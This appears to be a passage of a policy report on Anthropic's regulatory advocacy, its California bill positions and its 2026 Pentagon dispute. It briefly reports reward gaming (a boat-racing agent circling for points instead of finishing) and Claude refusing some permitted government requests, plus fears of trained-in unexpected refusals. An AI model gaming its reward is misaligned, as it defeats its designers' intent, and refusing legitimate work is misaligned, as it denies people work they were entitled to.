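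Only 9% of researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate survey. But most researchers thought that technology companies play too big a part in setting research priorities, and two-thirds wanted the people who create AI systems to be responsible for the systems' effects. Only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images, and academics and company researchers gave similar answers on this question.

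### Why the panel and the surveys differ

The institute chose its reviewers because they specialise in AI safety, governance and policy. People who think catastrophe is very unlikely seldom make a career of preventing it, so the panel probably has a larger share of worried people than the profession does. That doesn't make the reviewers wrong, and they have spent much longer on the evidence than someone filling in a questionnaire. Most AI researchers may know little about how a company organises its safety testing or handles whistleblowing, since expertise in a field such as computer vision doesn't cover either.

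The broad surveys have selection problems of their own. Only 7.6% of those invited responded to O'Donovan and colleagues, who expect that people interested in such questions were more likely to take part. The fieldwork was also two years older than the summer index. The reviewers graded each company against a fixed standard, while the survey respondents said what troubled them about AI, so someone whose main worry is misinformation could read the institute's evidence and still give every company a D for existential safety.

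A more representative panel would probably care more about present harms. If the companies were ranked only on the institute's grades for that domain, Anthropic would still come first, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would move ahead of Meta. The panel might also want different indicators, such as one for a company's effect on employment. None of the 37 indicators covers this, although jobs were the fourth most common worry among the researchers in the University College London survey. The institute could test how much its choice of reviewers matters by giving the same grading sheets to a random sample of researchers and comparing the results.

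## The charge that Anthropic uses fear to win regulation

The Future of Life Institute's index gives companies credit for advocating stricter safety rules. Critics of regulation distrust Anthropic for doing so, and accuse it of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening politicians and the public. Other critics think its warnings distract from harms that AI already causes, and some who fear a catastrophe think it asks for far too little. Letters that Anthropic and OpenAI sent to California officials provide evidence on parts of these charges.

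### The exchange of October 2025

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published a speech called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in *Import AI 431*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2025). He recalled being afraid as a child of shapes in the dark that turned out to be a pile of clothes on a chair. He argued that with AI, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

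Clark was afraid partly because developers can't reliably make an AI pursue the goal they have in mind. In 2016, when he and Dario Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they wrote about an AI that had learned to play a boat-racing game. It drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race, because hitting the same target over and over earned more points. Clark also worried that AI systems had begun to contribute code to their successors.

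His requests were mild by comparison. He wanted the industry to listen more to outsiders, and he urged people to "force us" to publish data on jobs, mental health, child safety and misaligned AI. But he also expected a crisis, and said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". People already suspicious of Anthropic could interpret that remark as a plan.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

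Reid Hoffman, a partner at the investment firm Greylock, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". Greylock has invested in the company, by his own account (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks responded by calling Hoffman a funder of "dirty tricks" against Trump, which had no bearing on whether Hoffman was right.

Amodei replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He argued that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them use its products. This argument is weaker than it looks, because most startups that buy Claude are not potential competitors. His better argument was that California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.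 He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

### Permission for chips and models

By March 2026 Sacks was co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, and his complaint had become more specific. In a podcast quoted by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative site, he said Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". Under such a regime, companies would need federal approval to release a model or to sell GPUs, the chips that run AI, anywhere in the world.

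He was partly right about chips. In Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, the company called strict export controls crucial. But Amodei had objected specifically to filling Chinese data centres with American chips, which is much narrower than wanting a licence for every sale. (Export controls also handicap Anthropic's Chinese rivals, so they fit both a security motive and a commercial one.)

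Anthropic's position on regulating models has changed. In a 2024 letter about an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, it asked legislators to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. The state would mostly punish companies whose carelessness led to harm, instead of policing them beforehand, which is nearly the opposite of licensing. In 2025 the company mainly asked for transparency. By June 2026, the proposals it published alongside its opinion survey included mandatory independent testing and a government power to block dangerous systems. Sacks's description fits those proposals far better than it fits the earlier letters.

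Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, a critical blog post, claims that Anthropic has called for government licensing "all along". The company's 2024 letters contradict that, and they also show that it announced its later change of position in advance. In an August 2024 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established, as they are in aerospace. Two years later, Sacks complained about an "FAA for AI", a reference to the US aviation regulator. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would queue for tests as Americans queue for driving licences, while China moved ahead.

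The Trump administration also began to control releases itself. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks warned against such limits, so he applied his principle to his own side too. Anthropic objected that a narrow way around one model's safeguards didn't justify a recall, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. That objection doesn't refute Sacks, because a company can want a legal procedure for blocking models and still think a particular block unjustified. Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* suggests that the episode could bring Anthropic the approval regime it wants, since the rest of the industry now wants a predictable process.

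### What four companies said and spent

SB 1047 was much stricter than SB 53. It would have covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and it would have required safety plans, risk assessments and outside audits. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Between those dates, the US Senate considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

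| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Ban on state AI laws (2025) | Political spending to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then judged that benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Supported | Opposed | $20 million to a committee that backs AI restrictions |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position on the bill; said after it passed that it could "live with it" | — | Says it doesn't fund such groups directly; its co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, which has raised over $125 million |
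| Google | Sent a letter of concern; the Future of Life Institute counts it as opposed | No public support; trade associations that include or represent it opposed | — | — |
| Meta | Sent a letter of concern | No public support | — | — |

(A dash means missing information, which is different from neutrality.)

Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047 on 23 July 2024, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reports. In his August letter to Newsom, Amodei wrote that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what Anthropic had wanted. He thought its benefits probably exceeded its costs but added that the company was "not certain of this". A coder might reasonably classify this as qualified support or as no formal position, but it was not a plain endorsement.

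OpenAI (2024) wrote to Scott Wiener, the bill's author, on the same day to oppose the bill. It argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, because the risks concern national security and a patchwork of state laws would drive companies away. Wiener complained that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He slightly overstated this, since OpenAI did object to giving state agencies responsibility for risks such as biological weapons. But that objection was about who should regulate, and OpenAI said very little about what the rules required. Amodei agreed that federal rules might be best in theory but expected Congress to act too late, so the two companies differed largely over whether California should wait.

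ThePrint reports that Google and Meta both wrote to Wiener with concerns, and that Meta thought the bill could make California unfavourable for developing AI.

Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, nevertheless list OpenAI among the bill's supporters. Timing can't explain the mistake, because their paper came out in October, well after the letter. A hurried reader might have stopped at OpenAI's sentence about supporting "the intent behind some of its provisions". Or someone may have confused the company with its staff, since the paper also cites an article about AI employees who backed the bill. (The same table calls the senator Anthony Wiener.)

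The mistake affects one of the paper's conclusions. Chun and colleagues write that opinion was "roughly split" within several groups, including large corporations, and their table lists two leading AI companies in favour and two against. With OpenAI in the correct column, the table would show one in favour, with reservations, and three against.

The $125 million in the spending column comes from all of Leading the Future's donors, while the $20 million comes from Anthropic alone, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI outspent Anthropic. The column also has no figures for Google or Meta, so it can't show who spent the most. It does confirm that Anthropic pays to promote regulation and that Leading the Future, which is linked to a co-founder of OpenAI, pays to resist much of it.

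### How warnings could pay

Following a safety rule often costs about the same whatever a company's size. A rule that costs $2 million a year would have taken about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its October 2025 rate of $7 billion a year, but it would take 10% from a startup with $20 million in revenue. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Townhall opinion column, applies this reasoning to the outside audits that Amodei wants Congress to require. Legal liability, by contrast, grows with the effects of a company's products, and the column points out that Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing AI development doesn't mention it.

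A careful company can gain from regulation even when all its competitors are large. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic noted that the safety plans required by SB 1047 resembled those that it, Google and OpenAI had already adopted, and called the burden feasible "for companies like ours". Such a law would make laxer rivals spend money while costing Anthropic little. Warnings about AI may also bring in customers, because a bank that believes AI is dangerous has a reason to buy from the supplier that seems most careful.

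Another concern is who tests the AI models. Two of Anthropic's investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund AI safety groups. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks described METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Shared donors don't make METR's results wrong, but a law that gave such groups official powers would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

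None of this requires anyone at Anthropic to be lying, since sincere warnings could have the same effects.

The exemptions answer much of this charge. If a rule applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a cost of $2 million will always be less than 0.4% of a covered company's revenue. Townhall imagines a federal approval process with a size threshold that Anthropic would meet and startups wouldn't, but the thresholds in the two California bills exempted small companies from the main duties. SB 1047 protected them less completely, because a newcomer with almost no revenue would still have had to comply if it spent $100 million on computing to train a model. A company with that much to spend could probably afford a safety plan, though.

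The behaviour of Anthropic's rivals also counts against the charge. If SB 1047 had protected established companies from new competitors, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed it, but all three objected. A narrower theory is that the law would have helped Anthropic against large rivals that spend less on safety. That may be true, but the purpose of the bill was to make careless companies spend more on safety.

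Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation looks plainly wrong. Chun and colleagues note that at least forty states introduced AI bills in their 2024 sessions. At the time, Anthropic was asking California to soften one of those bills.

Sacks is more persuasive about open models, whose weights anyone can download. These free models undercut companies that sell access to their own, and American startups build on them. In July 2026 he attacked attempts to label Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft, and said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) mentions two of his examples, Thinking Machines and Cursor, which both trained products on top of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Restricting such models could hurt American startups of any size, and a revenue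 exemption for developers wouldn't help them. A compulsory queue for testing could also hurt startups if it covered small developers, because they may run out of money while they wait.

The complaint about liability is only partly right. In 2024 Anthropic praised SB 1047 for tying a company's liability to the quality of its safety plan, and listed stronger liability for catastrophes among its preferred tools. Anthropic left liability out of its June 2026 proposals, even though it was the most popular measure in the company's own survey, and should explain why.

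Clark has made a more openly self-interested argument for regulation. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he argued on X that modest rules now could avert the kind of restrictive reaction that hit the nuclear industry. If he is right, early rules would benefit the whole industry, including companies that opposed them.

### Is fear a form of marketing?

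Critics who focus on AI's present harms distrust the warnings for a different reason. They argue that warning that a machine might end humanity also advertises it, because it implies that the machine is extremely powerful. Missy Cummings made a similar complaint about hype in military AI. These critics also object that the warnings distract from the people AI is already harming.

Sacks agrees with critics who focus on AI's present harms that Anthropic exaggerates. In May 2025 he accused the company of presenting "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern", according to Freedom Bunker. But he wants fewer rules, while most of those critics want more, aimed at different problems.

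Clark's speech offers some support for the marketing charge. While explaining his fears, he called Anthropic's newest model "excellent at coding", and in the next sentence he described signs that it was aware of being a tool. But it would be hard to show that pairing praise with warnings sells software. Companies might buy Claude because it writes good code and ignore the warnings, or the warnings might put them off.

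The most telling evidence for the charge of distraction is Anthropic's letter to Newsom. Anthropic urged the state to keep "a laser focus on catastrophic risks" when enforcing SB 1047, and called those risks the most serious and the least likely to be solved by the market. It didn't ask California to neglect other harms, but it clearly put catastrophic risks first. But Clark also wanted companies to publish data on employment and children's safety, and Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that would have blocked laws about present harms as well.

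California's experience counts against the idea that attention to catastrophe crowds out other legislation. The fight over SB 1047, the most prominent catastrophe bill, evidently didn't stop the state from passing other AI laws. Newsom signed 17 AI-related bills in the month before he vetoed it, according to Chun and colleagues.

### Does Anthropic ask for too little?

People worried about catastrophe read the 2024 letters very differently than Sacks did. *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supported SB 1047, lists some of the cuts Anthropic wanted. The company proposed eliminating the planned Frontier Model Division, which would have overseen developers. It also proposed removing the mentions of criminal penalties and the requirement that cloud providers check who rents large amounts of computing power. Most violations would be punished only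 if they caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

That last request is the hardest to defend. If a company truly expects a disaster that could kill thousands of people, punishing the company afterwards is a poor remedy, and it might not survive to pay. Anthropic also complained that the bill's whistleblower protections were too broad and open to abuse. Employees are often the only people outside management who know whether a company follows its safety rules, so it was odd for a safety-minded company to object to protecting them so broadly.

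Anthropic argued in its defence that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It said strict rules might write the wrong practices into law, and burdensome or illogical ones could discredit safety regulation for years. SB 53's history gives this argument some support. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, praised the "legislative restraint" of the later bill, which became law, according to AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite the concessions in it, because he objected to standards based only on a model's size and computing power, which Anthropic's amendments had left in place.

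In an interview, the journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark why private companies should build AI if it is comparably dangerous to nuclear weapons, which the US doesn't let them build. According to Thompson, Clark answered that AI is like a factory that produces cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide how to govern such factories. This is a fair reason not to ban AI altogether, but it also supports outside inspection, which Anthropic resisted in 2024 and had moved much closer to accepting by June 2026.

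### What the letters can't settle

The letters and votes support part of each charge. Anthropic has sought rules that it could meet more easily than laxer rivals, and by 2026 it wanted the government to have the power to stop releases. It prioritized catastrophe over other harms, and in 2024 it worked to weaken the strictest bill under consideration. No good evidence here shows that it created the wave of state laws. Nor does any show that it designed SB 53 to hurt startups, and its support for an exemption suggests that it did not.

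Anthropic's motive is harder to establish. Sacks conceded in March 2026 that the company might be acting from ideology rather than to shut out competitors, but said the result would be regulatory capture "regardless". If any rule that favours large companies counts as capture, much of food and aviation safety law would qualify, and the accusation of fear-mongering adds nothing to the charge of capture.

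Anthropic's advocacy has certainly hurt the company. Amodei says it gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that he also had to spend part of December 2025 in Washington trying to mend relations with the White House. A far worse clash over military use followed in 2026. A cynic could say Anthropic accepted all this to build its brand. It is harder to explain away the fact that Clark and Amodei were writing about AI that pursues the wrong goal more than four years before Anthropic existed. They probably believed in the danger before they had Claude to sell, though they could still be exaggerating it now.

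In September 2026 Sacks said that if Amodei and Altman think their unreleased models are too dangerous, they should slow down without asking for new laws. If they don't, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But a company that sincerely fears AI could fail this test, because it may also fear that less careful rivals would overtake it. Internal documents would be better evidence, such as a memo showing that a company chose a threshold to catch a particular competitor.

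## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic lost goodwill in Washington through its quarrel with David Sacks. The dispute with the Pentagon cost the company a contract worth up to $200 million and, by its own estimate in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, billions of dollars in other business. The dispute is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued and a judge described much of the two sides' correspondence in a public ruling.

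### From contract to ban

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the clearest account of events. With few exceptions, neither side disputes the facts it sets out. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human.

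That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, Dario Amodei and the Pentagon official Emil Michael exchanged draft clauses. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier if they couldn't agree.

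On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that normally applies to suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Anthropic is both essential and a danger to national security.

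Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Anthropic said the Pentagon's proposed compromise came with "legalese" that would let officials ignore the safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

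The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two results

On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
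| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct it covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate a system |
| Other measures at issue | Trump's order to all agencies; Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors | None |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
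| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: 2–1 for the Pentagon |

PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains the difference between the laws well, but wrongly names the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, as the author of the majority opinion. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary likely to commit sabotage. The appeals court majority had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, ETV Bharat reports, but held that the law before it depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Henderson objected that even this broader law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

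The rulings are harder to reconcile on retaliation. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The appeals court decided that the government had excluded Anthropic because the company refused contract terms.

Lin's evidence about motive is strong for the measures she considered. The restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties. In it, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The ban on unrelated business with contractors also did nothing to protect military software.

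She thought the continued negotiations showed that officials wanted to punish Anthropic in public and then quietly make a deal. That is less convincing, because officials could also have been using the designation as leverage to get the terms they wanted. Doing so would still misuse a security law, but it would not be punishing speech.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also change the law. An account of the July hearing before Lin, *dispatch from anthropic v department of war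 summary judgment* (2026), mentions a defence bill that would forbid designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the appeals ruling doesn't apply to other agencies. Vincent (2026) reported on the department's plans to finish the switch in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

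### Who should decide

The Pentagon argues on moral grounds that elected officials and the law should set the limits on military force. In this view, a supplier may decline the work, but it shouldn't sell a tool the armed forces depend on and then choose among their lawful uses of it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, the Trump-aligned think tank, and stresses the uncertainty that such restrictions create for the military. Michael gave an example in a court declaration, recalling that Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone them in real time to request an exception. The suggestion would worry any commander, though Anthropic seems to have meant it as a way to relax a ban, and Lin found no evidence that the company sought to approve ordinary operations.

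Anthropic defended its two exclusions with different arguments. On weapons, it argued that its own model, Claude, is not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. Some people with military experience agree. O'Brien and Toropin report that Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called the limits "reasonable" and thought language models "not ready for prime time in national security settings". Anthropic's argument could stop applying if the models improve.

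Amodei argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records about where people went and what they bought. Few analysts could combine them into profiles of individual people, but an AI might. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, supported this part of Anthropic's case in a court brief about the dangers of AI surveillance. Their concern is reasonable, but the problem is in the law, and Congress is better placed to fix that than Anthropic is through a software contract. Anthropic's exclusion is therefore easier to defend as a stopgap than as a permanent arrangement.

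The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, complicated its position by saying that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the statement. If that was true, accepting the exclusions would have made little practical difference to the military. But the two sides could still disagree about what counts as "mass" surveillance or enough human involvement, and the Pentagon did not want a company to have a say in deciding that.

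### Could Anthropic sabotage Claude?

Michael claimed in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence before Lin contradicts this. Once the Pentagon installs a model, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down, and can't see what users type. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it first.

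The appeals court worried more about what happens before Claude is installed. Anthropic acknowledges that it trains restrictions into Claude, and the court thought it might train a future version to refuse work that the contract allowed. PJ Media reports that Claude had already refused some government requests involving threat assessments and intercepted messages describing violence. At least one agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had requests refused because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Testing might also miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances.

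It is therefore fairly reasonable to fear that Claude will refuse unexpectedly, but not that Anthropic will shut it down remotely. But every developer trains its own models, so any of them could cause an unexpected refusal. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the only reason left to single out Anthropic was distrust of the company itself.

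That distrust is a stronger reason to choose another supplier than to impose the wider penalties. In March, Lin wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called Lin's decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

### How politicians and professionals read the refusal

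Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok stood to gain from the decision, wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization". Each man was judging how far the company stood from his own position. Officials were describing Anthropic as more extreme even though it had moved closer to the Pentagon's position. Its two exclusions had not changed since the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, and it had just offered to give up most of its other restrictions.

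NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes a very different description from Amodei, who accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said the exclusions concerned only "high-level usage areas". Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the intelligence committee, questioned whether politics had driven the penalties.

The briefs that outsiders filed in the Washington case are another sign of professional opinion. In April, 15 groups filed briefs for Anthropic, including former service secretaries, 149 former judges working with a campaign group, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The docket lists one for the Pentagon, by Thayer. These numbers are not a reliable measure of how professional opinion divides, because people file briefs when they feel strongly, and some filers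 cared mainly about free speech or government contracts. But Anthropic's support did extend beyond the left. The libertarian Cato Institute backed the company, and so did Dean Ball, an opponent of California's SB 1047.

### Customers and investors

Consumers pushed Claude past ChatGPT in the download rankings, but more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. Businesses risked more than consumers who installed a free app, because companies that sold to the government could lose their contracts.

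Download rankings compare how many people installed each app over a short period. They don't distinguish people who wanted to protest from those who were curious after seeing the news or had heard that Claude was good at coding. The 295% jump in ChatGPT uninstalls could also involve only a small share of users. If 1 in 1,000 users normally deleted the app each day, a rise of that size would bring the number to about 4 in 1,000.

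Anthropic's net trust in Morning Consult's tracking barely changed in the year to April 2026, and most Americans still had no opinion of the company. Trust questions cover people whether or not they use the company's product, so a small, motivated minority can change a download ranking without changing the average of a national poll.

There is little evidence on whether the rise lasted. In Verasight's June poll, three months later, ChatGPT still had about five times as many recent users as Claude, but Claude could have doubled its audience since February and still been that far behind. It would be more useful to know what share of early March's new users were still active in the summer. That figure doesn't seem to be public, and neither does a comparable poll from before the dispute.

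Investors also asked Anthropic about the designation, and a group of investment firms and charities filed a brief supporting the company. In November investors bought $81.3 billion of shares in Anthropic's stock market listing, the most any company has raised in one, according to Adevărul. They evidently didn't expect the ban to ruin the company. They may not have approved of the refusal, though, since people who thought it foolish might still have bought shares because they expected Anthropic to grow.

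Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael went on CNBC the day after the listing and said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained about the timing because the shares were falling. But they had already dropped from $111.50 to $97.17 on the first day, so Michael can't have caused most of the fall. They remained above the offer price of $83.

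### The safety panel's objection

The reviewers of the Future of Life Institute's safety index criticised Anthropic's military work even though the company had refused the Pentagon's terms. Their criticism had a reasonable basis, because the refusal left most military uses open. Anthropic permitted offensive cyber operations, and Amodei said in his 26 February statement that the company had never objected to particular military operations. Freedom Bunker reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks had collapsed, and Adevărul relays a report that Claude also helped in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

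Some of the panel's concern was about a reported link to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic may be unable to confirm or deny that link because it can't see the military's prompts, which weakens any claim that it knowingly took part. Without that access, Anthropic also had no direct way to find out whether the Pentagon was respecting the limits that the company had publicly defended. Those limits were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. A critic of its military work could fairly ask why it accepted an arrangement that depended so much on the customer's honesty.

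The refusal is still evidence of caution, since Anthropic risked a great deal for it, but it shows where the company's outer limits are. Those limits will seem far too permissive to someone who objects to any AI involvement in choosing targets, and intolerable to a general who wants no limits.

### What the polls asked

In *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) reports a Morning Consult poll that it commissioned. The poll is from 25 February, two days before the deadline. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covers a poll from the following month, after the Pentagon had carried out its threat.

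| | ITIF | Change Research |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 25 February | 8–12 March |
| Sample | 1,976 adults; these results cover only those aware of the dispute | 1,541 registered voters |
| Choice | Penalising Anthropic is "government overreach", or it is necessary for national security | Align with Anthropic, or with Hegseth and the Department of War |
| All respondents to the question | 50% overreach, 35% necessary | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth, 21% unsure |
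| Democrats | 57% overreach | 78% Anthropic, 4% Hegseth |
| Independents | — | 60% Anthropic, 17% Hegseth |
| Republicans | 39% overreach, 44% necessary | 14% Anthropic, 62% Hegseth |

(A dash means that the published summary gives no figure.)

The ITIF finding that half thought the government was overreaching applies only to respondents who were aware of the dispute. In the full sample, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about it, and only 12% had heard "a lot". If the "aware" group was the remaining 44%, then about 22% of all adults knew about the dispute and called the penalties overreach, and about 15% knew about it and called them necessary.

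People who follow such news also differ from those who don't. Democrats, for example, were more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, but party alone probably wouldn't change the ITIF result much. Replacing Republicans with Democrats in a tenth of the aware group would raise the overreach figure by less than 2 points. Differences in education, interest in technology or trust in the military might matter more. Weighting the full sample to match the population doesn't make the aware group representative.

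ITIF's key figures also include 47% for overreach and 29% for necessary, without saying which respondents these cover. If they cover all adults, the people who had heard little or nothing must have split about 45% to 24%, so they also leaned toward overreach. But people who first learn of a dispute from a pollster are mostly reacting to the question. The Change Research result has the same weakness, because its online questionnaire described the dispute to every respondent.

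The description was not quite neutral. It said Anthropic limits military uses "to prevent misuse", which favours the company. It also said Hegseth thinks AI companies must support national defence "without conditions", which makes him sound inflexible, and it named a prominent Republican. Change Research's claim that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines" contradicts its own figures, since Republicans sided with Hegseth by more than four to one.

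Republicans were nearly evenly divided in the ITIF poll, a change too large to be sampling error. Trump had attacked Anthropic by then, and many of his supporters may have followed him. The two polls also used different questions and sampled different groups, and a Republican could agree with Hegseth about the contract and still think a blacklisting excessive. These polls can't separate the possible causes.

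Questions about the principle avoid some of these problems. In the ITIF poll, 53% of all adults said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. When Change Research asked a similar question with a middle option, 42% would let the company decide, 23% wanted the two sides to compromise, and 17% would let the military use any important American technology. Support for company limits looks real but moderate, and some of it disappears when people can choose a compromise.

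### OpenAI's deal and the value of Mythos

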